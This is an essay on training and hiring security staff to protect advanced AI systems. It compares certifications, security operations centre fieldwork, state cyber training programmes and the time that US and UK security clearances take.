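Zabel and Muehlhauser thought it more likely than not that within ten years, by 2029, there would be demand for more than 25 security experts in roles focused on catastrophic risk. They called demand for more than 75 "plausible" if advanced AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

The demand arrived early. According to Ladish, by February 2024 Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-timers to a few dozen people under Clinton, who had come from Google, and it was due to double soon. If everyone on that team counts, Anthropic alone passed the lower threshold in less than half the time allowed, and doubling would have brought it near the higher one.

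Zabel and Muehlhauser were forecasting roles focused on catastrophic risk, so it is unclear whether every security job at an AI company should count, such as that of an engineer who protects customers' payment details at Anthropic. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver later estimated that there were about 120 contributors, or 40 to 60 full-time equivalents. The number of contributors passes the threshold of 75, but the number of full-time equivalents does not. The estimate also counts people at work, not vacancies. The forecast of more than 25 has almost certainly come true, and the higher one probably has too, depending on who is included.

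In 2019, some people advised against security careers. As far as one author remembered, they mainly worried that there might be few important security jobs over the next couple of decades. That now looks too pessimistic, at least about the AI companies.

The companies that created these jobs could offer much of what Open Philanthropy lacked. A security engineer at Anthropic has a recognisable job, a technically interesting system to protect and colleagues who can judge the work. Anthropic was able to hire dozens of people within two years, which suggests that much of Open Philanthropy's difficulty came from what it was offering. The AI companies' complaints to 80,000 Hours suggest that the shortage was also real.

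### Different motives and beliefs

If skill had been the only obstacle, an organisation could have hired an experienced professional and explained its concerns, as a reader of Bloomfield's review suggested. A reply in the discussion gave two examples of how this can go wrong.

In the first, a company with altruistic goals hired contractors because it feared a break-in would stop it from achieving them. The contractors wrote the kind of security policies that reassure business customers, and told staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. The company had explained its motives clearly, but the contractors had little reason to believe it, because many companies claim to care about something other than money.

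The second example was a conversation with the head of security at a large technology company about the harm that could follow if somebody stole powerful AI from a start-up. One of his recommendations was insurance to protect the start-up financially. The other person objected that insurance would not stop a foreign state from using a stolen language model to brainwash its citizens. His first reaction was that nobody could sue the start-up for that, though he then agreed with the objection. Bloomfield attributed this reaction to his being unused to thinking about risks beyond the company's own survival, rather than to callousness. Many security professionals also do not try to defend against states, because few of their employers expect them to.

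Security people also differ in how much risk they will tolerate. An abstract for a keynote at the AI Security Forum in August 2025 argued that the industry had spent years looking for universal solutions to problems such as malware and ransomware, and had succeeded only by combining many partial measures until the risk was acceptable. A bank can accept some theft because it can refund a stolen payment. People who think one stolen model could lead to a global catastrophe will ask whether any steady rate of theft is acceptable.

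A commenter on the 2019 post, who had done a little security work and had once tried to hire a security officer, reported that many acquaintances in the profession thought effective altruists were wrong about catastrophic risks, for various reasons. Many of them did worry that surveillance could help create a totalitarian state that would be very hard to remove. The commenter also suspected that security was harder to learn through a career than machine learning was, and suggested persuading people already well into security careers to take catastrophic risks more seriously.

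The commenter called these claims bold and unsubstantiated, and they still are. All the stories about security professionals who missed the point come from people on the other side of the disagreement, and nobody in either discussion had surveyed the profession. Clinton is at least one counterexample. In 2023 he had 11 years of security experience and called effective altruists "our community". He had both the skill and the motive that Open Philanthropy had looked for, and he went to an AI company.

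A difference in motives also does not settle how many people need both. The reader who had questioned Bloomfield's review concluded that a few advisers who understood the field might be enough, if they taught ordinary contractors what mattered. Another reader agreed that a consultancy could help, but thought each organisation still needed its own head of security, with authority to make decisions and responsibility for the results. A consultancy might be most useful for choosing that person, which Open Philanthropy had failed to do.

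### The funder tries again

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since moved closer to the approach to security that the commenter suggested in 2019. Its *Day in the Life* (2026) introduced Abbey Chaver as a grantmaker who specialises in information security. By then the funder had supported Heron, which advises people on security careers, and the RAND centre that wrote the 2024 report on model weights. In 2026 it also advertised for another security specialist to join Muehlhauser's team, in the recruitment notice *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. This job was more familiar than the one it had failed to fill, because a grantmaker decides which security projects to fund and does not have to protect several organisations at once.

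Chaver thinks mid-career security engineers from AI companies, large cloud providers and national security are among the field's scarcest people, and is interested in paying to teach security engineers about AI risk. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted people who knew about the risk to learn security. Chaver's approach takes less time if 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide is right that security people retrain more easily than AI people, but it depends on persuading professionals who may not share the field's beliefs.

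Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, now runs the *Navigators Incubator*, which pays participants for six months to two years while they develop a plan for a new organisation or project. The pay matches their current salary up to a generous cap. The first cohort is for AI security. Coefficient Giving is looking for people with experience in national security, industry or security research, because it believes most people working on catastrophic AI risk lack the security experience these problems require. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists the incubator as a fellowship.

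## The CISSP and the years of work behind it

ISC2, a professional body for security workers, awards the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) certificate, which recognises the kind of experience that Coefficient Giving now looks for. To earn it, a candidate must pass an exam, complete several years of relevant work and have someone vouch for that work.

ISC2 evidently thinks that a course and an exam are not enough to make a security professional. It may be right, but it sells the certificate and charges holders an annual fee, so its rules are weak evidence of how people learn. Studies of security staff at work are better evidence, and they only partly support ISC2's view.

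### What ISC2 counts as experience

ISC2's *CISSP Experience Waiver Updates* (2026) requires five years of full-time work in at least two of eight domains. These are security and risk management, asset security, security architecture and engineering, communication and network security, identity and access management, security assessment and testing, security operations, and software development security. The years can come from several jobs. Part-time work counts if it is at least 20 hours a week, and 2,080 hours count as one year, so someone who works 20 hours a week needs two years to earn one year of experience.

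ISC2 accepts unpaid internships as work experience if the organisation confirms them on headed paper. A degree in computing or a related subject reduces the requirement by one year, as does any one of 25 approved credentials, eight of which are ISC2's own. A candidate who has both can still take off only one year, so everyone needs at least four years of experience. ISC2 last revised the list of credentials on 1 April 2026, when it removed those that did not meet its standards. One of these standards is a match of at least 90 per cent with two or more domains.

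After the exam, the candidate has nine months to apply. According to ISC2's *Apply for Certification*, another ISC2-certified professional must confirm that, as far as he knows, she has described her experience truthfully and is in good standing in the industry. If she doesn't know such a person, ISC2 will endorse her on proof of employment. ISC2 also audits a random share of applications.

The endorser's statement is much less informative than a MATS mentor's reference. The endorser only confirms that the candidate did the jobs she listed, and the procedure doesn't require him to say whether she did them well.

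Someone who passes the exam without enough experience can become an Associate of ISC2, and then has six years to gain the five years of experience the CISSP requires. A 23-year-old can use this status to show an employer that she knows the material, but she is not yet a CISSP. The American National Standards Institute's overview, *ISC2 Certified Information Systems Security Professional*, describes the certificate as mid-level and not designed as a first route into the profession.

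If ISC2 accepted a twelve-week fellowship as an internship, it would count for about three of the 60 months required, so no research fellowship could turn a beginner into a CISSP. But this follows from how the certification is defined and shows little about skill. The rule also doesn't require the experience with advanced persistent threats that RAND asks for from SL3 upwards. A CISSP may have spent five years approving access requests and writing risk assessments at a firm that no foreign state ever attacked.

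### A practical exam with no entry requirement

Penetration testers break into clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. A well-known certificate for them, the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP), has no prerequisites, unlike the CISSP. The training company OffSec awards it to anyone who passes a practical test.

The candidate connects to a simulated network and has 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into six machines. Three stand alone and are worth 20 points each, half for getting in and half for taking full control. The other three are worth 40 points together and imitate an office network in which the intruder already has a username and password. She needs 70 of the 100 points to pass. She then has 24 hours to write a report that would let a competent reader repeat every attack.

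| | CISSP | OSCP |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience | Five years, or four with a waiver | None |
| Test | An exam based on eight domains | A day of attacking six machines, then a report |
| Who vouches for the candidate | A certified professional, or ISC2 | Nobody |
| What the certificate shows | Broad knowledge and time in the job | Ability to break into a small prepared network |

Candidates do not have to take OffSec's course, although OffSec recommends it and says its exercises take more than 40 hours. OffSec's *PEN 200 Onboarding A Learner Introduction Guide to the OSCP* suggests that 200 to 300 hours or more of practice often gives the best results. At 35 hours a week, that is six to nine weeks. A fellow who already understood networks, operating systems and basic scripting could probably prepare for the exam during a programme as long as MATS's. OffSec adds that people who complete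 more than 50 practice machines pass more often, though determined students are likely both to complete more machines and to pass.

Passing would prove some skill, but not that she was ready to work unsupervised. SpecterOps, a company that does this kind of testing, describes the certificate as mainly for beginners in *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025). It warns that some techniques from the course could interrupt a client's service or expose passwords. In the exam, a candidate can restore broken machines to their original state up to 24 times and can have that limit reset once. She also knows that every machine has a way in, whereas an analyst defending a real network may spend hours on an alert that turns out to be harmless.

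ISC2 does not accept the OSCP in place of a year of work experience, although it accepts more basic credentials such as CompTIA's Security+. The 90 per cent rule may explain this, because the OSCP is almost entirely about attack. However, OffSec tells people who pass that they may be able to claim 40 points towards the continuing education that ISC2 expects of its members.

### What analysts learn on shift

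Interviews are a poor way to find out what security work teaches, because analysts are busy and wary of outsiders. For *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers* (2014), Sundaramurthy, Case and colleagues instead had three students work as analysts in security operations centres, the teams that watch organisations' networks for intruders. The students worked there for a little over two months, two at companies and one at a university, and an anthropologist taught them how to record what they saw.

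One company monitored about 350,000 devices with 20 first-level and two second-level analysts. Software compared records of network activity with known patterns and raised alerts. The analyst on the main screen had three minutes to deal with each alert and passed anything that would take longer to a colleague. The two swapped places every two hours.

One alert concerned a server that was distributing a file designed to exploit a flaw in Java, a widely used software platform. The analyst opened the website and found an odd page with a single link, supposedly to a well-known program. He downloaded the file and ran it through online malware scanners, most of which flagged it. The operations manager then asked him to check every machine in the same part of the network, because the company had seen intruders take over whole sections of that type before. Several other machines were sending and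 receiving suspicious traffic.

A good student could learn on a practice range that a page with one link and a flagged file is a bad sign, but only someone who knew this company's history would have thought to search the neighbouring machines. The fieldworkers found a lot of knowledge like this, which experienced staff passed on in person and mostly hadn't written down.

Analysts at the three centres also learned to work with unreliable alerts. At the larger company, engineers wrote the rules that raised alerts, and a badly designed rule could flood the main screen with false ones. Analysts therefore tried out each new source of alerts on a separate screen before relying on it. They cared less about whether a sensor was accurate than about whether anyone could act on what it reported. Nobody knew which alerts were real until an analyst had looked, whereas the teacher of a course usually knows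 in advance. When an alert was false, the right response was often to ask an engineer to change the rule.

The same study contains good evidence that this work doesn't always take years to learn. At the larger company, new analysts read and did exercises on their own, then watched experienced colleagues for a few weeks, and then worked while those colleagues watched them. They were ready for shifts after at least two months. At the other company, newcomers followed a senior analyst for a few days and then handled simple cases by themselves, taking on harder ones as they improved.

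Two months is shorter than most research fellowships. A programme that put its fellows on shift could probably produce first-level analysts if an employer gave them access and experienced colleagues had time to watch them. But first-level analysts pass difficult cases on, and the larger company considered them for its incident management or engineering teams only after they had performed well for two years. Sundaramurthy and colleagues called their results preliminary and did not measure how many intruders the students missed.

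Newcomers need their colleagues' trust as well as access to the systems. Jisc, which runs Britain's university network, explains in its comment on this fieldwork, *an anthropologist learns about incident response* (2014), that responders handle sensitive information and share it only with people who need it. A newcomer first has to show that she is useful to the team. She can learn much of the rest only by doing the work, since the experts could not write down everything they know. A fellow who leaves after three months has little time to earn this trust, and her colleagues have less reason to spend time teaching her.

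### Decisions under pressure

During an incident, analysts have to act before they understand what is happening. Cho, Happa and Creese (2020), in *Capturing Tacit Knowledge in Security Operation Centers*, interviewed ten mid-level and senior staff for about 40 minutes each and asked how they would handle three hypothetical incidents. In one, a flood of traffic had knocked a grocery chain's website offline. In another, someone had found malware on the laptop of a worker who maintained a power plant's control systems. In the last, ransom demands were appearing on more and more computers in a hospital.

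For the grocery chain, the analysts wanted to find the root cause before repairing anything, and one of them called skipping this step a common mistake. At the hospital, they would first stop the spread and leave a full understanding for later. But they could not unplug everything. If a machine kept a patient safe, they would let forensic specialists decide whether to disconnect it. They also had to judge when to alert the executive in charge of security, and would rarely do so before confirming the facts unless something critical to the organisation was at risk.

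A course can teach both rules, to find the cause first and to stop the spread first, but it is harder to teach people which one to follow during an incident. Experience may well add that judgment, but Cho and colleagues did not show that it does. They began by assuming that senior analysts have knowledge that novices lack, interviewed no novices, and did not try to find out whose answers would have worked best.

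Some answers suggest that experience does not lead everyone to the same judgement. The ten split evenly on whether three warning signs at the power plant belonged to a single attack. In a multiple-choice exercise on the grocery case, two people who said they would check the logs, and three who said they would block some of the traffic, admitted that this was not what they should do. Experience may have taught them when to depart from recommended practice, or they may have picked up bad habits.

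The interviews are more useful on how people learn. More than half of the participants preferred watching a colleague to reading instructions, and one found it stressful but helpful. Another thought looking over someone's shoulder was good for a while, but that an analyst only starts to understand by examining the network traffic herself. The university centre in the earlier fieldwork had reached a similar conclusion about newcomers who sat and took notes. Cho and colleagues recommended simulated incidents as one way to pass on such knowledge without waiting years for real ones.

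A simulation can set a deadline, but it is less good at reproducing the tenth incident of a bad month with an unhelpful manager. In *Burnout in Cybersecurity Incident Responders*, Nepal, Hernandez and colleagues studied 35 incident responders, using their reports about themselves and their jobs and records of their digital activity. High workload, time pressure and lack of management support were among the factors associated with burnout. An employer who hires someone with five years' experience of these conditions knows at least that she has stayed in the work, which an exam cannot show.

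### Other people's systems and one's own mistakes

Finding a weakness is often the easy part of a security operator's job. At the larger company in the 2014 fieldwork, the internal red team discovered that attackers could send commands to a database through one of the company's websites. The operations team searched its records and found that at least one outsider was already trying. Incident managers then held a call with the red team, and the company contacted the programmer who wrote the site's code. Two months into the study, the company was still working on a fix.

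An OSCP candidate would have finished her task when she got into the database. The operations staff had to get help from a programmer who had not planned to spend his week on their problem and might have thought his code was fine. None of these studies measured how people learn to persuade engineers. People who are bad at it may leave security, in which case those who stay for years were already persuasive. Either way, a research fellow with no authority over anyone's systems gets little practice at persuading engineers.

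Security teams also have to persuade the people who pay for them that they are worth the money. According to Sundaramurthy and colleagues, nobody notices the value of an operations centre until there is a major breach. One of the three centres they studied counted the cases each analyst closed, which made a difficult investigation look like slow work. Another told its managers success stories, but managers without a security background struggled to understand them.

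A later episode from the same research shows what people can learn by working with a tool after they build it. *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* (Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues, 2017) describes four years of fieldwork in which five students took jobs at three corporate and two academic centres. The first student had to search 70 gigabytes of records a day to trace infected machines. Each case took him about ten minutes, and he had at least 15 a day. The researchers and analysts built a simple program that collected the information automatically and cut the time per case to ten seconds.

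The program was a success by any normal measure, and a paper could have ended there. Then the centre's manager noticed how easy it looked and told an employee who dealt with compliance to use it too. The employee wasn't comfortable with the work, which was outside his job and expertise, and he still found the program too technical. The researchers had to redesign it with his help before every analyst could use it. If they had left after the first version, they would not have learned about this problem and would have thought their work was done.

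### When five years teach very little

The same fieldwork is the best argument against measuring expertise by years of work. The researchers had expected exciting investigations and found mostly boredom. The 2017 article opens with Adam, a composite of several analysts they met. When he started, he tried to investigate alerts properly, but the systems kept denying him access. His employer counts the cases he closes. He now follows the written procedure, hands anything difficult to someone else and waits for his shift to end.

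Sundaramurthy and colleagues explain this as a vicious circle. Managers give access and freedom only to analysts whose skills they trust. Analysts without that access and freedom cannot try new approaches, so their skills do not grow and their managers continue to distrust them. The researchers say this makes learning on the job nearly impossible. They also observed that analysts stuck in repetitive tasks catch easy attacks but overlook advanced persistent threats, which take more skill and effort to detect.

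Adam could spend five years like this and meet a large part of ISC2's requirement. If he also handled access rights, he would have the two domains it requires. An AI company that hired him for his certificate would get someone with almost no practice against the attackers it fears most. Interviewers would learn more by asking what he was allowed to investigate, and what he did when the procedure did not fit, than by asking how long he has worked.

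In *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*, Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues based this explanation on six months in a corporate centre and checked it against notes from a university one. They link burnout to poor judgement and frequent departures. Counting years of work therefore misses some good people, because an employer who treats analysts as Adam was treated will lose many of those who most wanted to learn.

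Employers create part of the shortage of security staff themselves if they ask for five years' experience, do not provide first jobs and wear out the analysts they have. A shortage of experienced people can exist alongside plenty of capable beginners whom nobody will hire. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), a study of twelve professionals who test clients' defences, starts from a chronic lack of such testers and says that much software is not tested enough as a result. ISC2 has little reason to emphasise employers' part in the shortage, because its certificate is worth more when employers ask for experience.

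Varied experience may matter more than long experience for people who look for flaws in software. Daniel Votipka, then a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, interviewed 25 software testers and independent hackers about how they search for flaws and how they acquired their skills. The study's main finding, according to Swiss Cyber Storm's announcement of his conference talk (*Daniel Votipka*), was that the two groups followed similar processes but got different results, mostly because the breadth of their experience differed. His dissertation, *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, reaches much the same conclusion about experts and non-experts.

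This is good news for short programmes that train security researchers. A tester who has worked on one product for ten years may have seen fewer kinds of flaw than a student who has spent a summer on fifty deliberately broken programs. A mentor can choose those programs so that the student learns something new from each, which rarely happens in an ordinary job. Votipka later worked on education to help people build up this experience. The interviews cannot prove that breadth causes success, since better hackers may also be more curious and so try more things. Breadth also prepares someone to find flaws, which is only one part of keeping a company's model weights safe.

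Someone young and self-taught can be very good at attacking systems. In capture-the-flag contests, teams compete to break into prepared systems and retrieve hidden files, much as OSCP candidates do. A nineteen-year-old who has entered dozens of them may have seen more kinds of attack than many people with a CISSP, but ISC2 would still require years of work before certifying her. An employer who insisted on the certificate would overlook her. It would also be unwise to put her in charge of incident response because of her contest results, since contests don't involve keeping a hospital running or dealing with a colleague who refuses to install a fix.

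### AI tools and the first job

AI could shorten those years by giving beginners abilities that used to take a long time to learn. It could also take over the routine work they now learn from. Both effects existed on a small scale before today's AI systems. The program that cut ten minutes to ten seconds took over a tedious task and let people without specialist skills respond to infected machines. Sundaramurthy and colleagues thought the compliance employee eventually broadened his skills by using it, although he had first been asked to do work he did not understand.

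His example shows why a tool's ability is a poor guide to its user's. He could close a case in seconds because the program found the machine's owner and the evidence of infection. If it had named the wrong machine, he might not have noticed, but the analyst who had traced infections by hand probably would have. The same caution applies to evaluations in which an AI system carries out an attack by itself. Anthropic's results with automated red-teaming, for example, don't show how a beginner would perform with such a system or what she would learn from a year of using it.

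OffSec avoids the problem in its OSCP exam by banning both AI chatbots and tools that find and exploit flaws automatically, because it wants to test the candidate's own skill. This makes the OSCP a reasonable measure of what someone understands, but a worse measure of how she will perform in a job where her employer expects her to use AI. Candidates could sit a second paper with an AI system available, ideally one that sometimes gives confident wrong answers, to test whether they can catch the mistakes.

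A trial of whether AI replaces experience would need novices and experienced analysts, some with an AI system and some without, to work on the same incidents. The novices would then work on new incidents without help. If novices with AI matched the experienced analysts on the first incidents but did badly on the new ones, the AI would have replaced experience without helping the novices gain it. An employer might accept that for routine alerts, but it would be a bad choice at an AI company, where an intruder might have tampered with the system the novices relied on.

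AI may easily supply some of what experienced analysts know. In the case of the infected Java file, the manager remembered that whole sections of the network had been compromised together before. An AI system with access to the company's old cases could have found the same pattern, and the company would still have that knowledge after the manager changed jobs. AI would do less well with knowledge that nobody recorded, such as which engineer will take a warning seriously. How much it can supply therefore depends partly on how diligently people write things down, and the larger company's staff documented a great deal on an internal website.

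Most of the jobs were also in routine work. At that company, 20 of the 22 analysts worked at the first level, where they sorted alerts under a three-minute limit and could earn promotion to incident management and engineering. If AI did the sorting, the company might need only a few first-level analysts. Those who remained could have more interesting work than Adam, but there would be fewer entry-level jobs, and ISC2 would still require newcomers to have four or five years of work experience.

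The second company in the 2014 study paid a contractor to handle the lowest tier of cases and used software to close some minor ones automatically. It still trained newcomers by giving them the simpler cases that remained and a senior analyst to ask. Companies that hand easy alerts to AI could do the same, and could also let beginners work through old incidents whose outcome is known. They would have to pay beginners for work that a machine does faster, and some of those beginners would leave for a competitor once they had learned the job.

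## Intelligence agencies, military units and security clearances

Some governments pay beginners to learn security and then keep them for years. Israel's army drafts future hackers at 18, and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, accepts applicants with passes in two school exams. This is good evidence that a novice can become a security operator without first spending a decade in industry. But these employers combine teaching with long service, legal powers and access to secrets, which a research fellowship cannot easily copy.

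### Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. It intercepts and decodes communications, breaks into foreign computers and helps defend Israel's own, much as the National Security Agency (NSA) does for the United States. Cohen and Freilich (2024), in *Israel*, put its staff at up to 10,000, compared with about 40,000 at the NSA. The study is well informed but may be too flattering, because Freilich is a former deputy national security adviser of Israel and much of the evidence on training comes from former commanders.

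The Israeli army looks for talent in secondary schools and tests candidates intensively, and Military Intelligence, which includes Unit 8200, gets first pick of the recruits. Selection for Unit 81, a secret technology unit, is nearly as tough as for Unit 8200. According to Cohen and Freilich, about 10,000 people a year meet Unit 81's initial criteria, several thousand are screened, and a few hundred join it or similar units. MATS can choose only among people who apply, whereas conscription lets the army choose from most of an age group, including people who would rather have gone straight to a technology company.

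Many of the recruits already have some experience. Some of the best had jobs at technology companies before they turned 18. About 30 per cent of Unit 8200's cyber staff attended Magshimim, a programme for teenagers from disadvantaged areas. Its pupils take two three-hour classes a week for three years and do about ten hours of homework a week. At 40 weeks a year, that would be about 1,900 hours over the three years, nearly what ISC2 counts as a year of full-time work.

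The formal military training is short. According to Cohen and Freilich, 500 to 600 soldiers a year learn offensive operations at the Ashalim school in Beersheba, in courses that typically last 20 weeks and teach the skills they will need in their units. In another course, trainees defend a model city that has a railway, a stock market and a nuclear reactor against simulated attacks, and see the consequences when they fail. Former members of Unit 8200 describe about six months of initial training, with working days of 12 to 18 hours. Some research fellowships last at least as long, though with shorter working days.

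The recruits have to keep serving after training. Compulsory service lasts 32 months for men and 24 for women, and members of Unit 8200 often serve longer, about four years on average. Soldiers who take a degree before their service typically have to serve five years. Those in Talpiot, a programme for exceptional science students, serve at least nine years, including their studies.

A former deputy head of Unit 8200 thought that the recruits' inexperience and rapid turnover were advantages, because newcomers were less rigid and change often came from below. RAND, by contrast, emphasises experience. Both could be right, because a 19-year-old may well notice a new way into a network, but she works in an organisation whose senior officers have seen many operations and whose veterans return for reserve duty.

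Every year, between a few hundred and about 1,000 top cyber experts leave the Israeli military for industry and universities. The upper figure is more than the number of people MATS has taken in its entire history. It is less clear how much of their skill comes from their service. In a press article kept in the CIA's online reading room, former members of Unit 8200 and outside observers wonder whether graduates succeed because of the unit or because it picked people who would have succeeded anyway. Comparing graduates with recruits who narrowly missed selection would help to answer this, as a similar comparison would for MATS.

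The army also retrains soldiers it did not originally select for cyber work. Combat soldiers near the end of their service can take a seven-week course that prepares them for jobs in commercial security. A more intensive programme, Maagalim, trains combat soldiers inside Unit 8200, and its graduates can stay for two years as paid professionals. The army evidently believes that these soldiers can learn the work, but data on how many find security jobs and do them well would be better evidence of that than the existence of the courses.

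### GCHQ and the NSA

GCHQ is a civilian agency and cannot conscript anybody. Its *Cyber Specialist Development Programme*, which closed to applicants in January 2025, required passes in English and maths at GCSE, the exams that British pupils usually take at 16. Candidates did not need a technical background and could start at 18. GCHQ offered trainees £25,856 a year during 18 months of lectures, supervised laboratory work, simulations and time in the team they hoped to join.

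Trainees had to complete a nine-month probation and pass the programme before they could be promoted to operator or developer in the Computer Network Exploitation team, which breaks into adversaries' computers. The academic part led to a certificate equivalent to the first year of a degree. This is a modest amount of theory for 18 months, so GCHQ presumably expects trainees to learn much of the job from colleagues.

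GCHQ's *Cyber Practitioner Development Programme* is similar, but applicants need a basic knowledge of Windows or Linux. Trainees alternate between study and rotations through technical teams, where they work on real projects, and each has a mentor and a "buddy". According to a notice on the careers website Uptree, applications closed in January 2026 for training that starts in January 2027. Successful candidates therefore wait about a year to start training. In that time, a MATS fellow could have applied, finished the main programme and started an extension.

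The National Cyber Force, a partnership between GCHQ and the armed forces, also recruits through a fast-track military scheme. The scheme is open to experienced professionals and to people with strong technical skills or aptitude, and does not always require formal qualifications.

All these details come from recruitment notices, which describe the agencies' plans but not their results. GCHQ gives no pass rate, and someone who qualifies after 18 months is a junior operator, not an expert. Still, GCHQ would probably not spend so much on people without technical experience if few of them became useful. The Google programme that Jason Clinton described also took 18 months, but it started with strong software engineers.

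The NSA asks for more education. According to a recruitment notice, one of its programmes accepts people with a bachelor's degree and no work experience, but the degree must be in a technical subject and include at least four upper-level maths courses. Such programmes generally last three years, and participants move between jobs across the agency. Their work may include finding vulnerabilities, analysing sophisticated malware and developing ways to collect intelligence from foreign networks. The notice lists a salary of $87,362 to $123,388 a year.

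Other programmes in the NSA's *Full-Time Work With Full-On Training* prepare people to analyse intrusions or defend national security systems. The computer network operations programme is for professionals who already have a background in security or low-level software development, so the NSA doesn't train beginners for every job.

### What the state adds to teaching

A well-funded charity could copy most of the formal teaching by running a 20-week course, hiring former operators as tutors and building a model city for students to defend. It would struggle to provide the supervised work on real targets that comes next. For example, a GCHQ trainee might learn a way into a certain type of network and try it on a real target a few months later, with an experienced colleague beside her. If it failed because the target had changed its equipment, she could work out why and try again the following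 spring, long after a research fellow would have left.

The trainee also has legal authority for her work. GCHQ's operators infiltrate adversaries' computers under legal safeguards and oversight. A fellow who did the same would be committing a crime, so he can practise only on systems that he owns or has permission to attack. This restriction matters most for people who want to take the attacker's role. A defender needs no special powers to guard her employer's network, and an AI company could give a fellow that experience if it trusted him enough.

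Secret knowledge is harder to replace. A government analyst can study state attacks that never become public, and might learn from them which of a company's weaknesses a foreign intelligence service would try first. If she later joins an AI company, she still has to keep those cases secret, so she can insist on an expensive precaution but may be unable to explain why it is worth the money. Her knowledge will also go out of date as attackers change their methods.

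Agency training doesn't cover everything an AI company needs either. GCHQ's exploitation team trains people to get into networks. Someone from that team should be good at spotting how an intruder might reach the model weights, but may never have had to persuade a researcher to give up access to the weights, or to fix a server without interrupting anyone's work. People from the agencies' defensive teams would be a closer match for most security posts.

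State programmes are strong evidence that novices can become security operators through deliberate training. They are much weaker evidence that a fellowship could train them in three months, because neither the Israeli army nor GCHQ relies on a few months of teaching alone.

### How a company and its staff get American clearances

A person usually needs a government's permission, called a security clearance, to see classified information. In the United States, a private company also needs government approval before its staff can use their clearances. The process has five main steps.

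1. A government office or an already approved company needs the new company for classified work and sponsors it. The company cannot apply for itself, according to the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile. DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request* explains that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then checks whether the company really needs access.
2. The company submits its forms by day 20, and its key managers' fingerprints and requests for investigation by day 45, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruitment website. DCSA requires clearances for at least the senior manager, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats.
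3. The government decides whether the company is eligible. Until it does, neither the company nor its employees may see classified information, according to the eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations.
4. The company puts forward employees who need access for a classified contract. *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?*, from the same recruitment website, explains that a contractor can do this only for its own staff, and that employees cannot apply for themselves.
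5. Investigators look into each employee's background, and officials then decide whether to grant the clearance.

An ordinary fellowship cannot begin the clearance process because it has no classified contract. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm guide, explains that the contract papers must specify the security requirements and the level of clearance, so an organiser's belief that clearances would be useful is not enough. A company with its own facility clearance could get visiting fellows cleared only by employing them and giving them work that required classified information.

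A fellowship could avoid this problem by placing people in jobs at an organisation that already does classified work. It would then be closer to a government training scheme than to MATS, and the organisation would probably want its recruits to stay longer than a summer.

### How long clearances take

A Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes 243 days on average, according to figures that ClearanceJobs, a recruitment website, reported from a 2026 meeting between officials and industry. Starting the application takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the final decision 126. A Secret clearance, the level below, takes 197 days. A Top Secret clearance takes nearly three times as long as MATS's twelve-week summer programme.

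Other official figures, in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), look much better, mainly because they count only the investigation and include only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. The council also publishes government-wide times for the whole process, but Jones noticed in *DCSA Processing Times* that it gave 104 days for Secret clearances in one report and 92 days for the same quarter in the next, without mentioning the change.

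| What the figure covers | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' employees, whole process, average of all cases (ClearanceJobs) | 243 days | 197 days |
| Whole government, whole process, late 2025 (Jones) | 205 days | 92 or 104 days |
| Investigation only, fastest 90 per cent (Performance Accountability Council) | 60 days | 40 days |

The council's figures in the bottom row also include some people who need a similar investigation for other reasons. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a 2023 review of seven intelligence organisations, which found that several had not accurately recorded or reported how long clearances took. The first row is the most useful for an AI company planning to hire somebody, because it covers contractors' staff and includes the slow cases.

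The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of people going through vetting start work sooner, on a preliminary decision, although only about half of the agencies supplied data for the latest estimate. These recruits may still spend months on unclassified tasks, because starting work does not by itself give them access to secrets. The Defense Department's rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, allow temporary access during an investigation only in exceptional circumstances.

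People who already have clearances can be cleared to start much sooner. Within the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, accepting someone's earlier vetting takes about two days. A short programme for people with current clearances could therefore be practical inside a suitable organisation. But most of them would already have worked for the government or its contractors, so it would mainly teach experienced people about AI.

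British applicants also need a sponsor. The two main levels of clearance are the Security Check and Developed Vetting. GCHQ requires Developed Vetting, which gives access to more sensitive material. The government aims to complete 85 per cent of Security Checks within 25 days and the same share of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) reports that the service completed only 7 per cent of Developed Vetting cases on time in April 2022 and 54 per cent by November. Jarvis (2025), a minister, told Parliament in *Vetting* that the service was now meeting its targets. When another member of Parliament asked about the longest waits, Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*, repeated this but declined to publish detailed figures. If the targets are still 25 and 95 days, Britain is considerably faster than the United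 States, though outsiders cannot check this.

### What the rules mean for AI companies

The Defense Department's rules reserve national security positions for American citizens. As an exception, a foreigner may get limited access to support a specific defence programme if no cleared or clearable citizen can supply the same expertise. The exception might suit one specialist, but an AI company could not use it to clear a team of foreign engineers.

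Britain's rules vary by employer. GCHQ accepts dual nationals if one of their nationalities is British, but they must normally have lived in Britain for seven of the last ten years. The RAF's *Cyber Operator* notice is stricter, requiring recruits to have been British since birth and never to have held any other nationality except Irish.

AI companies recruit researchers and engineers from all over the world, so these rules would divide their staff. Foreign-born employees who have become U.S. citizens can get an American clearance, but permanent residents in the same jobs normally cannot.

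Suppose officials warn a cleared security manager at an AI company that a foreign intelligence service has found a way into one of the company's storage systems. The engineer who knows that system best is an Indian citizen. The manager can ask him to take it offline, but if the warning is classified, she cannot tell him why. He may reasonably object that this will stop an expensive training run. She could bring in a cleared engineer who knows the system less well, or ask the officials for a version of the warning that she can share. Both would take time, and the officials would have to agree to the second.

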